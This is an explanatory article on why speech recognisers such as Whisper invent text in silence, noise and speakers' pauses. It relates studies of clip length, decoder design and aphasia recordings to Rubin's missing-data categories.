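The first column of results falls and then rises as the clips get longer. Padding can't fully explain this, because Whisper does badly both on one-second clips, which get 29 seconds of added silence, and on thirty-second clips, which get none. The sound doesn't determine which words Whisper invents. When a file changed length, the new invented text matched the original at most 31% of the time.

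The exact percentages are best treated with some caution, because the third experiment produced a very different rate. Whisper wrote words on about 41% of its 8,272 clips, which were ten seconds long to begin with, against 11.6% of the ten-second clips in the table. Barański and colleagues don't explain the difference. The type of sound mattered less, with rates ranging from 31.4% for background noise to 48.9% for sounds of unclear origin. Animal sounds produced the most loops.

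Speech in the same window seems to make invented words less likely when the gap is short. One second of sound led to words in half the cases when it was alone, but almost never when it was next to speech. The effect weakens as the gap grows, perhaps because adding thirty seconds to a ten-second clip extends it into a second window that may contain no speech.

The fifth experiment replaced the added sounds with silence. The overall rates were similar, as the comparison with Warren's listeners showed, but the types of invention differed. With silence, 67.5% of the detected inventions contained a listed phrase and 34.1% contained a loop. With added sounds, 21.6% contained a listed phrase and 80.3% contained a loop.

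### The commonest value or a random draw

Writing "thank you" during silence is close to what statisticians call single imputation by the mode, which fills every blank with the most common value. If most people in a survey are nurses, everyone who leaves the occupation blank is recorded as a nurse. That is the likeliest guess for any one person, but the finished table contains too many nurses.

At temperature 0, Whisper takes the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the most likely sentence. Beam search gets closer by keeping several partial transcripts and comparing their total probabilities. When Barański and colleagues widened the search from one partial transcript to five, detected inventions in speech with added sounds rose from 19.5% to 28.2%, and the share containing a listed phrase rose from 25.3% to 52.5%.

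The 40,000 one-off outputs involve no chance at temperature 0, although they look more like random draws. They vary because the recordings differ. Chance enters when Whisper reruns a window at a higher temperature. GDELT Project's *experiments with whisper asr model parameters non determinism temperature increment on fallback* found that transcripts varied substantially from run to run, and quoted Whisper's creators, who trace this to windows that fail a check. A "thanks for watching" to which the model assigns high probability passes the check at temperature 0, so Whisper doesn't rerun that window.

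Even the reruns fall short of multiple imputation, because Whisper's software keeps only the first attempt that passes, whereas multiple imputation keeps all its draws so that an analyst can compare them. An analyst who followed Whisper's method with Dev's income would redraw it until the figure looked ordinary, then report only that figure.

### Recognisers that can emit nothing

Whisper's decoder can stop, but it has no symbol for "no word here" that it can write and then move on. Other designs have one. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the recogniser chooses a character or a blank for every short frame of audio. The software then merges repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so that "c c – a – t t" becomes "cat". If $\pi$ is a sequence of choices over $T$ frames, the probability of a transcript $y$ is the sum over all sequences that reduce to it:

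$$P(y\mid a)=\sum_{\pi\to y}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(\pi_t\mid a)$$

Given silence, a CTC model should output a row of blanks, which gives an empty transcript. To write "thanks for watching", it would have to output a wrong character in at least 19 frames, and outputting "t" wouldn't make "h" any more likely. In the hypothetical Whisper example, only the first word was a guess, and each later word had a probability of at least 90% given the words before it.

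That independence has a drawback. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) notes that CTC models are prone to linguistic mistakes and often need a separate language model. Transducers compromise by adding a network that takes account of the text so far, but they can still emit a blank at each point in the audio and move to the next frame.

De Oliveira and colleagues compared seven recognisers on noisy speech and on speech that other software had cleaned up. In the heaviest noise, the Whisper models left out the fewest words and added the most. One loop was so long that it added more than twenty words for every word spoken. Parakeet, a transducer, got 95.0% of the words right in the noisy recordings, against 94.1% for Whisper large-v3-turbo and 85.6% for human listeners. A recogniser can evidently cope well with noise without a free-running decoder. Still, *The Anatomy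 of an ASR Hallucination* points out that transducers and CTC models dominate commercial speech recognition, but researchers have not studied their internals in the way they have studied Whisper's. Their record may therefore look better partly because fewer people have examined it.

### Recognisers built on language models

Many newer recognisers connect an audio encoder to a large language model already trained on vast amounts of text. If a strong prior alone caused invented text, these recognisers should invent more than Whisper. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), using about 26,470 recordings of people reading set sentences. In one condition they erased 30% of the audio in chunks, then counted the extra words in the transcripts.

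| Recogniser | Decoder | Extra words | Share from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | Whisper's own | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Whisper's own | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite-Speech 8B | Language model | 10,187 | About half |
| Granite-Speech 2B | Language model | 7,689 | About half |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | Language model | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Language model | 1,353 | 3% |

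Ginjala and colleagues stress that Qwen3-ASR added 38 times fewer words than Whisper small, but it added less than eight times fewer than Whisper large-v3. Granite 8B did about as badly as large-v3, so having a language model as the decoder clearly doesn't by itself determine how many words a system adds. They point instead to how much each system compresses the audio before decoding, which Granite does heavily and Qwen3-ASR only slightly. The systems also had different training data, so this is only a plausible explanation.

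Ginjala and colleagues also inserted silence, which, unlike erasing audio, removes no spoken words. The recognisers ranked similarly in both tests. The error rates of Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen barely changed, while those of Whisper and Granite rose almost in proportion to the amount of silence.

Recognisers can add words even when no audio is missing. On 511 undamaged recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 added 9.62 words per hundred spoken, compared with 0.96 for American accents. All five recognisers with language-model decoders stayed below 3.1 on the Indian-accented recordings. Speech that is clear to a person may still give a model only weak evidence of the words if the model was trained on too little similar speech.

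Recognisers built on language models make errors of their own. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) found that they sometimes translate speech they should transcribe, or carry out a spoken instruction instead of writing it down.

General audio models, which answer questions about sound, can report silence in words. *MECAT* (2025) gave several of them two segments without speech, far too few to estimate how often they invent it. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B reported someone saying "I'm going to go ahead and do that" in the first, while the newer Qwen3-Omni-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro found no speech in either.

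None of these comparisons includes gpt-transcribe or gpt-live-transcribe. OpenAI's transcription reference shows the log-probability and compression figures that whisper-1 returns for each segment, but gives no figures for how often its successors invent text.

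## Do Rubin's missing-data categories predict when models invent?

Most of the evidence suggests that Rubin's categories don't predict when a recogniser invents text. If they did, a developer could judge how far to trust a transcript from how the recording lost its words. The categories predict whether filling the gaps will bias the result, but other factors determine whether a model writes anything at all.

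### Three ways for an answer to go missing

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore why data are missing. Until then, researchers had usually assumed that values went missing totally at random, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018).

The framework starts from the complete data $y$, which means every value, whether or not anyone recorded it. A second list, $r$, has a 1 for each value the analyst can see and a 0 for each missing one. This splits $y$ into an observed part, $y_{\text{obs}}$, and a missing part, $y_{\text{mis}}$. The missingness mechanism is the probability of the pattern of gaps, given the complete data:

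$$P(r\mid y_{\text{obs}},\,y_{\text{mis}},\,\psi)$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the unknown quantities that govern the gaps, such as the loudness of the noise. The categories differ in how much of the data this probability depends on.

| Category | Definition | Audio example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random (MCAR) | The probability depends on neither part of the data: it equals $P(r\mid\psi)$ | A faulty memory card wipes one answer in five, whatever the answer |
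| Missing at random (MAR) | Given the observed part, it doesn't depend on the missing part: it equals $P(r\mid y_{\text{obs}},\psi)$ | A canteen is noisier than an office and the file notes the room, but within each room noise hides "yes" and "no" equally often |
| Missing not at random (MNAR) | It depends on the missing part, even given the observed part | People say "no" more softly than "yes", so noise hides more noes |

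The online guide *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale with flat batteries. The missing readings are MCAR because the batteries fail regardless of anyone's weight.

The name "missing at random" is misleading. In the canteen example, answers from one room are much more likely to be missing than answers from the other, and the gaps look random only after the analyst accounts for the room.

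The definition of "missing at random" (MAR) has also changed. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's version concerns only the gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. This difference led two statisticians to disagree in print about a dataset with no gaps. Daniel Heitjan called the data MAR because the condition can't fail when nothing is missing. Peter Diggle said they weren't MAR because each value's chance of being recorded depended on the value itself.

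### When an analyst can ignore the mechanism

Let $\theta$ be what the analyst wants to learn, such as the share of people who say "yes". The likelihood of a given $\theta$ is the probability it gives to the data in hand, and it has to allow for every value the missing part could have taken:

$$L(\theta,\psi)=\int f(y_{\text{obs}},y_{\text{mis}}\mid\theta)\;P(r\mid y_{\text{obs}},y_{\text{mis}},\psi)\;dy_{\text{mis}}$$

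If the data are MAR, the mechanism doesn't vary with $y_{\text{mis}}$, so it can move outside the integral:

$$L(\theta,\psi)=P(r\mid y_{\text{obs}},\psi)\;f(y_{\text{obs}}\mid\theta)$$

Only the second factor contains $\theta$. The analyst also needs $\theta$ and $\psi$ to be distinct, meaning that the value of one doesn't restrict the value of the other. The first factor then multiplies the likelihood of every $\theta$ by the same amount, so dropping it doesn't change comparisons between values of $\theta$. Statisticians call such a mechanism ignorable. A Bayesian analyst also needs independent priors for $\theta$ and $\psi$.

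Claims about how an estimate would vary over repeated samples need stronger conditions. Rubin required the observed data to be "observed at random" as well as MAR, and the two conditions together amount to a form of MCAR, a term his 1976 paper didn't use. Seaman and colleagues show that weaker conditions are enough for likelihood-based estimates: distinct parameters, and MAR for every pattern of gaps that could have arisen.

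An analyst can ignore the mechanism without ignoring the gaps. The canteen data were MAR because the analyst knew which room each answer came from, so an analyst who discards that record can no longer treat the data as MAR.

### A thousand spoken answers

In a made-up survey, 1,000 people answer a question aloud, 600 with "yes" and 400 with "no". People say "no" more softly, so noise hides 160 of the noes and only 40 of the yeses. The analyst can hear 560 yeses and 240 noes, which is 70% "yes". Filling the 200 gaps in the same proportion adds 140 yeses and 60 noes, so the completed survey is still 70% "yes", although only 60% of people said it.

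If the faulty memory card wipes 200 answers at random, it removes 120 yeses and 80 noes on average. That leaves the audible answers at 60% "yes", so filling the gaps from them gives the right result.

Noise in the canteen can hide as many answers of each kind as the soft voices did. Suppose 600 people answer in the office, 520 with "yes" and 80 with "no", and all are audible. The other 400 answer in the canteen, 80 with "yes" and 320 with "no", and noise hides half of each.

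| What hides the 200 answers | Hidden "yes" | Hidden "no" | "Yes" among audible answers | "Yes" after filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft voices (MNAR) | 40 | 160 | 70% | 70% |
| Memory card (MCAR) | 120 | 80 | 60% | 60% |
| Canteen noise, filled room by room (MAR) | 40 | 160 | 70% | 60% |

Only 20% of the audible canteen answers are "yes", so the analyst correctly fills the canteen's 200 gaps with 40 yeses and 160 noes. All three rows have the same number of gaps, so the bias can't be inferred from that number.

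A poor filling method can still bias the result even when the mechanism is favourable. A recogniser that always wrote the most common answer would put "yes" in all 200 gaps. In the memory-card example, this would give 68% "yes" instead of the 60% that honest filling gives.

The analyst often can't tell which row applies. If the file contains only the totals (560 yeses, 240 noes and 200 gaps), they fit a group with 600 yeses in which people say "no" softly just as well as a group with 700 yeses in which noise hid a fifth of the yeses and a fifth of the noes. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that for any MNAR model, there is a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well but predicts different missing values. Distinguishing the two models requires evidence from outside the observed data,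 such as a recording from a second microphone close to the speakers.

### A survey that a referendum could check

Slovenia's vote on independence from Yugoslavia in December 1990 provided such evidence. Only votes cast in favour counted as "yes", so anyone who stayed at home counted as "no". This matters for the comparison with silence because every "don't know" in an opinion poll hid a real "yes" or "no", even if the respondent would not vote.

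A month earlier, a survey had asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence, whether they favoured secession and whether they would attend the vote. About a quarter gave no definite answer on independence, attendance or both. Rubin, Stern and Vehovar later compared ways of handling these gaps. *A multifaceted sensitivity analysis of the Slovenian public opinion survey data* (Beunckens, Sotto and colleagues, 2009) reproduces their estimates.

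| Treatment of "don't know" | Estimated share voting for independence |
|---|---|
| Drop everyone without a definite answer to both questions | 92.9% |
| Assume MAR, using independence and attendance | 89.2% |
| Assume MAR, using all three questions | 88.3% |
| Assume MNAR, with each gap depending on the answer it hides | 78.2% |

In the vote itself, 88.5% of the electorate chose independence. The MAR estimates were very close, but the MNAR model's estimate was ten points too low, even though its assumption that opponents were less willing to answer sounds more realistic.

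Rubin and his co-authors concluded that MAR may be a plausible assumption in surveys like this one. Beunckens and colleagues are more cautious, because four of the non-random models they tried fit the survey equally well but gave estimates ranging from 74.1% to 86.7%. The MAR counterpart of each model gave 89.2%. Beunckens and colleagues also found that the models furthest from the real result depended heavily on a few unusual respondents. Still, the vote showed which estimate was best, and a recogniser's user rarely has an equivalent check.

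The good result also relied on other answers from the same people. Someone who says they favour secession and plan to vote will probably vote for independence. The rest of a sentence similarly helps a recogniser infer a word hidden by a cough, but a long silence has very little such context.

### Missing words and written words

Whether a recording fails to capture words somebody said is a separate question from whether the recogniser writes something.

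| | Recogniser writes nothing | Recogniser writes words |
|---|---|---|
| The recording hides words | An omission | A guess, possibly right |
| Nobody spoke | A correct transcript | Invented text |

Rubin's categories apply only to the upper row, because they assume that a hidden value exists. *Learning What Not to Impute* (2026), which presents a method for filling in tables, makes the same distinction between "meaningful" missingness and the ordinary kind, and applies MCAR, MAR and MNAR only to the latter. A clip of room tone has no missing words, so it is trivially MAR in Heitjan's sense, whether Whisper transcribes it as "thank you" or leaves it blank.

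Even in the upper row, the mechanism can't directly affect whether the recogniser writes. Let $a$ be the audio and $m$ the mechanism that produced the gap. The recogniser receives $a$ and nothing about $m$, so

$$P(\text{writes}\mid a,m)=P(\text{writes}\mid a)$$

If one phone network drops speech at random and another drops mainly soft voices, but both leave the same two seconds of silence, the recogniser is equally likely to invent a sentence in either call.

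A mechanism can still matter indirectly by changing which sounds reach the recogniser. People with aphasia tend to leave longer pauses, and Koenecke and colleagues found more inventions in their recordings. But the category doesn't determine whether inventions become more or less common, because MCAR gaps could be very long and MNAR gaps could be too short to cause trouble.

Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 non-speech files to fixed lengths, and Whisper invented text far less often at ten seconds than at one or thirty. Rubin's categories can't explain this difference, because none of the files contained hidden words, so the missingness was the same at every length.

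Changing the model gives a similar result. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) ran two versions of Whisper on the same non-speech collections. On city sounds, the small model invented text for 67.0% of clips and large-v3 for 95.2%. On noise recordings from the MUSAN collection, the small model invented text more often than large-v3, at 79.2% against 63.1%. Those differences must come from the models and how they respond to particular sounds.

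A chatbot can also respond to the same kind of gap in different ways. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), van Buuren asked the language model gpt-4o-mini 400 questions about short passages, ten times each, with and without the passage. When the passage was missing, the model gave the same correct answer every time for 13.5% of the questions and the same wrong answer every time for 10.2%. For 43.8%, its answers varied. One question was what "AFC" stands for, and its passage was about American football. Without the passage, the model kept giving the name of the Asian football body.

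The experiment withheld the whole passage each time, but the model had already learned more about some subjects than others. Van Buuren didn't compare MCAR, MAR and MNAR, and the instructions asked for an answer of one to three words, so the experiment is better evidence of what a model writes to fill a gap than of whether it fills one.

### Language models that fill in tables

The most direct test of the categories uses language models to fill in missing data. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the values from 29 tables, asked five language models to restore them, and compared the results with those of six conventional methods. For MCAR, every value had the same chance of removal. For MAR, the chance depended on a related column that remained visible, and for MNAR, higher values were more likely to be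 removed.

To score a method, they squared the gap between each filled-in value and the true one, averaged the squares, took the square root and divided it by the column's range. A score of 0.2 means a typical guess is off by a fifth of the range. In the table below, MICE and missForest are conventional methods that predict each column from the others. The figures for real tables are for 20% missing values, and those for synthetic tables are overall averages.

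| Method | Real, MCAR | Real, MAR | Real, MNAR | Synthetic, MCAR | Synthetic, MAR | Synthetic, MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.308 | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.422 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.188 | 0.196 | 0.345 | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.433 |
| MICE | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.475 | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.429 |
| missForest | 0.242 | 0.283 | 0.453 | 0.188 | 0.224 | 0.425 |

Every method did worst on MNAR data, with errors 1.5 to 2.7 times as large as under the other mechanisms. Rubin's categories therefore predict how good a language model's guesses are, much as they do for older methods.

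The models' advantage on real tables may partly reflect memorised training data. The researchers chose the 20 real datasets by asking Gemini for suggestions, expecting them to be in the models' training data. On the nine synthetic tables, which could not have been in that data, MICE did better under MCAR and MAR, and all four methods were about equal under MNAR.

The experiment provides much less evidence about invention. Its prompt told the models not to return a blank marker such as "NaN" or "?", so they had to write a value in every gap under every mechanism. Mangussi and colleagues measured hallucination by how often a model failed three times to return a valid table, after which their software filled the gaps with column averages. On the synthetic tables, this happened in 14.94% of cases for GPT-4.1 Nano, 1.85% for Mistral's Devstral 2 and none for the other three models.

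Those are mainly failures to follow the required format. This measure would count a model as hallucinating if it wrote "?" because it didn't know, but would not count a confident, baseless number. The paper concludes that hallucination is more likely with unfamiliar data, but it gives the failure rates only for synthetic tables and doesn't break them down by missing-data mechanism. The larger errors it reports on unfamiliar tables are better evidence, although estimating a real value poorly is a different fault from inventing text where there was only silence.

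### Are rare inputs a better explanation?

A rival account is that models invent text when the input is unlike their training data. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 recognisers on speech from audiobooks, meetings, courtrooms, medical consultations and other settings. They used LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, as the baseline and measured how much each other collection differed from it. The rise in the invention rate had a correlation of 0.91 with this difference.

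For Whisper large-v3, the rate was 0.3% on audiobooks, 4.5% on medical conversations, 10.1% on meetings and 15.8% on speech recorded around the home. In one home recording, somebody said "ripped ocean jumper" and the model wrote "Thank you." All of these recordings contain speech, so the account covers cases unrelated to silence.

The measurement has two problems. The first is that LibriSpeech isn't Whisper's training set, so the distance measures how much a recording differs from an audiobook, which may or may not mean that Whisper was trained on few such recordings. The second is that the invention rate relies on another language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the errors into types. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human judge on 60% of examples, while two humans agreed with each other on 71%. It also labelled every HuBERT transcript of deliberately corrupted audio as a hallucination. HuBERT has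 no free-running decoder like Whisper's, so the label probably covers garbled words as well as fluent inventions.

Rarity might also explain the clip-length results if ten-second sounds were common in training and both shorter and longer ones were rare, but nobody in these studies measured this. Ordinary inputs can also lead to inventions. When Frieske and Shi trained a recogniser on audiobooks with repeated false transcripts, it often copied the false sentences into its transcripts of other audiobook recordings. The cause was the bad training text, since the test audio was not unusual.

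The rival account at least addresses the right event, because it relates what a model writes to the audio it receives. But an unfamiliar sound doesn't have to produce a sentence. The model's output depends on how it generalises to sounds that were rare in its training data, and Rubin's framework becomes useful again here.

### The silence missing from the training set

The strongest argument for the framework concerns the training data. Developers often cut recordings down to the parts with speech, so the training set is a selected sample. A model trained on it may never learn what to output when nobody speaks.

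Suppose developers keep every window that has words in its transcript but only a fraction $s$ of those with an empty one. Among all windows with a certain sound, let $e$ be the share whose transcript is empty. A model that learns the selected data perfectly will give an empty transcript the probability

$$P_{\text{train}}(\text{empty}\mid a)=\frac{s\,e}{s\,e+(1-e)}$$

The effect depends on how often that sound is captioned with words. In this made-up case, captions contain a sign-off such as "thanks for watching" over 20% of closing music but only 1% of room hum.

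| Empty windows kept | Probability of "empty" for room hum | Probability of "empty" for closing music |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 80% |
| One in ten | 91% | 29% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

This is an MNAR mechanism, because a window's chance of going missing from the training set depends on its transcript. It biases the model towards writing text, and the framework predicts the size of the bias. Whisper's developers included windows without speech at a reduced rate, so part of this argument may apply to Whisper. In the hum column, the model would still favour an empty transcript by ten to one, which suggests that moderate thinning can't be the whole explanation.

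Developers could instead use a voice activity detector to select windows by their sound. The gaps in the training set then depend only on the audio, as in MAR, and the model learns correct probabilities for the sounds that remain. But even this benign mechanism leaves the model untrained on silence, the input that causes trouble, because it removes every silent example.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, provide evidence for this explanation, as they often describe pictures that nobody has supplied. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), these descriptions are not noticeably different from descriptions of real images. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that 14 such models answered without relevant visual evidence at rates between 57.3% and 75.0%.

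Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the fault to training sets that contain no absent or mismatched images. The training loss, the score that training tries to reduce, then doesn't depend on how the model answers when there is no image. They suppose that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

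$$p(\text{answer}\mid q,\varnothing)=\int p(\text{answer}\mid q,v)\,\hat{p}(v\mid q)\,dv$$

Here $q$ is the question, $v$ a possible image and $\varnothing$ the absence of one. If someone asks what is wrong with a chest X-ray but supplies no X-ray, the model answers as if it had a typical one. This is statistical imputation, but the averaging over possible images is an assumption. The loss doesn't determine how the model behaves without an image, and the model might equally have declined to answer.

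Their experiment supports the part about training. They trained ten models, in 15 runs, on data that included blank and mismatched images with instructions to decline. The share of unsupported answers was between 45.0% and 88.2% before this training and between 2.9% and 18.1% after it. General training in refusing questions didn't have this effect, so the blank and mismatched images themselves seem to matter.

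Some of this should carry over to speech. Whisper's software supplies a language token and a task token even when the audio is silent, much as a user's question prompts a model to answer about a missing picture. Ahmed and colleagues also argue that a vision-language model can score well in training while ignoring the image, because many answers are easy to guess. At least one of five models they tried could answer 46.1% of their questions without seeing anything. But a recogniser that ignored the audio would get nearly every word wrong, so ordinary training already forces it to use the sound when somebody speaks.

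## What the studies of speakers with aphasia found

People with aphasia often pause for a long time while they search for a word, so recordings of their speech contain the kind of gap in which Whisper tends to invent text. In Broca's aphasia, a non-fluent form, speakers struggle to produce words and use short sentences. In Wernicke's aphasia, a fluent form, they speak in full sentences but use wrong words or sounds.

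Koenecke and colleagues used a voice activity detector to measure the non-vocal share of each of their AphasiaBank recordings, meaning the fraction of its duration in which the detector found no voice. This share averaged 41% for speakers with aphasia and 15% for the comparison group. Transcripts of people with aphasia also contained more inventions, as we would expect if pauses lead to them, but the pauses seem to explain only a modest part of the difference.

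### Thirteen thousand clips, each transcribed twice

Koenecke and colleagues cut interviews with 437 people in the United States into 13,140 clips, each about a sentence long. Of these, 5,335 came from people with aphasia and 7,805 from the comparison group. The researchers sent every clip to OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper twice, in April and May 2023.

The researchers used the second run to detect invented text. Correctly transcribed words usually come out the same both times, but invented ones often change, because Whisper reruns doubtful windows with more randomness in its choice of tokens. A program picked out clips whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the human transcript. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 clips. These clips produced 312 transcripts with invented text, so 125 clips must have had it in both runs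 and 62 in only one.

This method misses any invented text that is identical in both runs. It probably undercounts high-confidence stock phrases, such as "thanks for watching", in particular. Koenecke and colleagues also left out text in other languages because it would have taken too long to check. Their overall figure of 1.4% of clips is therefore likely to be low.

They sorted the inventions by the harm they could do.

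| Category | Share of the 312 transcripts | What the speaker was describing | What Whisper added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes | 19% | A boy who was going to take an umbrella | "so he killed a number of people" |
| False names, relationships or health conditions | 13% | A girl who asks her father to rescue a cat | "That's my daughter." |
| False authority, such as video sign-offs and web links | 8% | A ball that lands in a father's lap | An invitation to visit the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency |

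In all, 38% of the 312 transcripts fell into at least one category, or about one in every 220 transcripts the study produced. Many of the others were loops or harmless additions. Some of the coding is debatable. For example, when a speaker described a family waving and yelling from a truck, Whisper added "That was pretty, extremely barbaric", which the researchers counted as a demographic stereotype.

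### Clips, hours or words

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from people without it (p = 0.019, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time). The gap remained when Koenecke and colleagues compared 6,046 clips from speakers matched on age, gender, race, education and first language, with rates of 1.82% and 1.16% (p = 0.044).

However, clips from speakers with aphasia averaged 15.5 seconds and 12 words, against 7.8 seconds and 16 words for the comparison group. The result therefore depends on whether one divides by the number of clips, seconds or words.

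| Clips with inventions | Speakers with aphasia | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100 clips | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Per hour of audio | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Per 1,000 words spoken | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The comparison group did worse per hour of audio. Counting by clip is still reasonable, because the software pads a typical clip from either group to one 30-second window. But the raw gap between the groups is small enough that switching from clips to hours can reverse it.

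### How much the pauses explain

Within each group, clips with invented text had only slightly more non-vocal time than clips without it. Among speakers with aphasia, the non-vocal share was 42.4% in clips with invented text and 40.6% in clips without, a difference of about a quarter of a second in a clip of average length. In the comparison group, the shares were 16.2% and 15.4%.

The difference looks larger when all speakers are pooled, at 29% against 26%. This is partly because speakers with aphasia, who pause more anyway, supplied 49% of the clips with invented text but only 40% of the other clips. Averages could also hide a strong effect limited to a few very long pauses.

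Koenecke and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an invention (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) while the other factors stay the same. With $p$ for the probability of an invention, its main terms are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+0.951\,s+0.368\,A+0.056\,n+\dots$$

Here $s$ is the non-vocal share, $A$ is 1 for a speaker with aphasia and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of words spoken. Raising $e$ to a coefficient gives an odds ratio. For the non-vocal share this is $e^{0.951}$, or 2.6, but that compares a clip with no pauses to one that is nothing but pause. A more realistic change is from the comparison group's average of 15% to the aphasia group's 41%:

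$$e^{0.951\times 0.26}\approx 1.28$$

The extra pausing therefore raises the odds by about 28%. Having aphasia raises them by a further 44%, since $e^{0.368}\approx 1.44$. Speaking four fewer words per clip lowers them by 20%. Multiplying these three effects gives an odds ratio of 1.48, close to the 1.42 in the raw counts.

Both main estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 1.02 to 1.60 for the effect of the pauses and 0.97 to 2.16 for the effect of aphasia, so either effect could be close to nothing.

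The pause result also weakened in the study's other regressions. When the researchers matched speakers on demographics, the coefficient for non-vocal share fell to 0.798 (standard error 0.556). When they also matched clips on speaking rate and non-vocal share, it fell to −0.158 (standard error 0.992). Neither coefficient differs reliably from zero. The coefficient for aphasia rose to 0.517 in the first regression and 0.947 in the second.

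The paper gives the invention rates in that last sample of 2,352 clips as 0.02% and 0.006%. This must be a mistake, because a single clip would be 0.04% of the sample. If the figures are proportions, the rates were 2% for speakers with aphasia and 0.6% for the comparison group, about a threefold difference even though the two groups had similar pace and pauses.

Non-vocal time in seconds was a better predictor than non-vocal share, with a significant positive coefficient in all four regressions that used it. This fits Barański and colleagues' experiments, in which one second of added sound almost never led to an invention but ten seconds often did. A 25-second clip with ten one-second pauses has the same non-vocal time and share (ten seconds, or 40%) as one with a single ten-second pause, although the second is probably much more likely to lead to an invention. A better test would therefore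 record the length of the longest pause.

Of the two groups in the study, the one with longer pauses had more inventions, as Zolkepli's summary says. The evidence that the pauses themselves caused the inventions is much weaker.

### Six services and a wider gap

Mei and colleagues published their study in June 2026, but its main transcripts date from October 2023. The same five researchers again used AphasiaBank, so the study is not an independent replication. This time they cut the interviews into whole turns, each containing everything a person said between two questions. They had 4,342 clips from 321 speakers with aphasia, averaging 39 seconds and 27 words, and 1,843 clips from 216 other speakers, averaging 71 seconds and 100 words. They dropped clips containing words the human transcribers could not make out, which probably removed some of the hardest speech.

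Researchers compared Whisper with services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft and Rev AI. All six had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia, but only Whisper's transcripts contained confirmed inventions.

To find inventions, the researchers scored the transcripts on several measures of similarity to the human version. They read the transcripts of 1,198 files with extreme scores and listened to the suspicious ones. This confirmed 56 inventions, 53 of them for speakers with aphasia. The invented text was in another language in 35 files, resembled video captions or website text in 16, repeated phrases in four and plausibly continued the sentence in two (one file evidently counts twice). Koenecke and colleagues had excluded text in other languages, and without those 35 files only 21 inventions would remain.

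Invented text appeared in 1.2% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 0.16% of clips from other speakers. The aphasia group also had far more inventions per hour, so the difference has the same direction whether it is measured per clip or per hour.

The search method may have widened the gap between the groups. An invented sentence of nine words adds a third to a 27-word transcript but only 9% to a 100-word one, so inventions in the comparison group's long turns were less likely to produce an extreme score. This may be partly why, in the study's regression, each extra second of audio lowered the odds of a confirmed invention by 11%, even though a longer recording gives Whisper more chances to invent something.

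The table shows the coefficients of this regression and the earlier one as odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last row also uses the average non-vocal share of each group.

| Change | Odds ratio, spring 2023 transcripts | Odds ratio, October 2023 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker has aphasia | 1.44 (0.97 to 2.16) | 4.5 (2.3 to 8.9) |
| Non-vocal share 10 points higher | 1.10 (1.01 to 1.20) | 1.24 (1.18 to 1.30) |
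| Non-vocal share higher by the average gap between the groups | 1.28 (gap of 26 points) | 1.30 (gap of 12 points) |

The coefficients behind the October column are 1.508 for aphasia and 2.127 for non-vocal share. In both studies, the typical difference in pausing raises the odds by about 30%. The estimated effect of aphasia is much larger in the second study, but it depends on only three inventions in the comparison group. If the reviewers had missed three more, the raw ratio between the groups would be about half as large.

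A further regression separates the types of aphasia. Relative to the comparison group, the odds were about 8 times as high for Broca's aphasia, 13 times for Wernicke's and 20 times for global aphasia, the most severe type. Wernicke's aphasia is a fluent form, so its high figure suggests that wrong words and sounds matter as well as halting speech. However, only 19 speakers had Wernicke's aphasia and 12 had global aphasia.

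The services that invented no text sometimes failed to return a transcript. Google's Chirp model returned none for 113 clips, AssemblyAI for 75, Microsoft for 38 and Rev AI for 29, compared with 12 for Whisper. More of these failures came from speakers with aphasia. Amazon's service also invented nothing but failed on only nine clips, so avoiding inventions doesn't have to mean more omissions.

### Editing the recordings

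In February 2024, Mei and colleagues tested some possible causes directly. They took 241 recordings and made seven edited versions of each:

- ten seconds of silence at the beginning
- one second of white noise at the beginning
- one second of white noise in mid-sentence
- white noise throughout
- everyday noise throughout, at two levels of loudness (two versions)
- a cut in mid-sentence that removed the rest of the recording

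Whisper invented text in 150 of the 1,928 original and altered files. White noise throughout, the louder everyday noise and the early cut each raised the number significantly, but the added silence did not.

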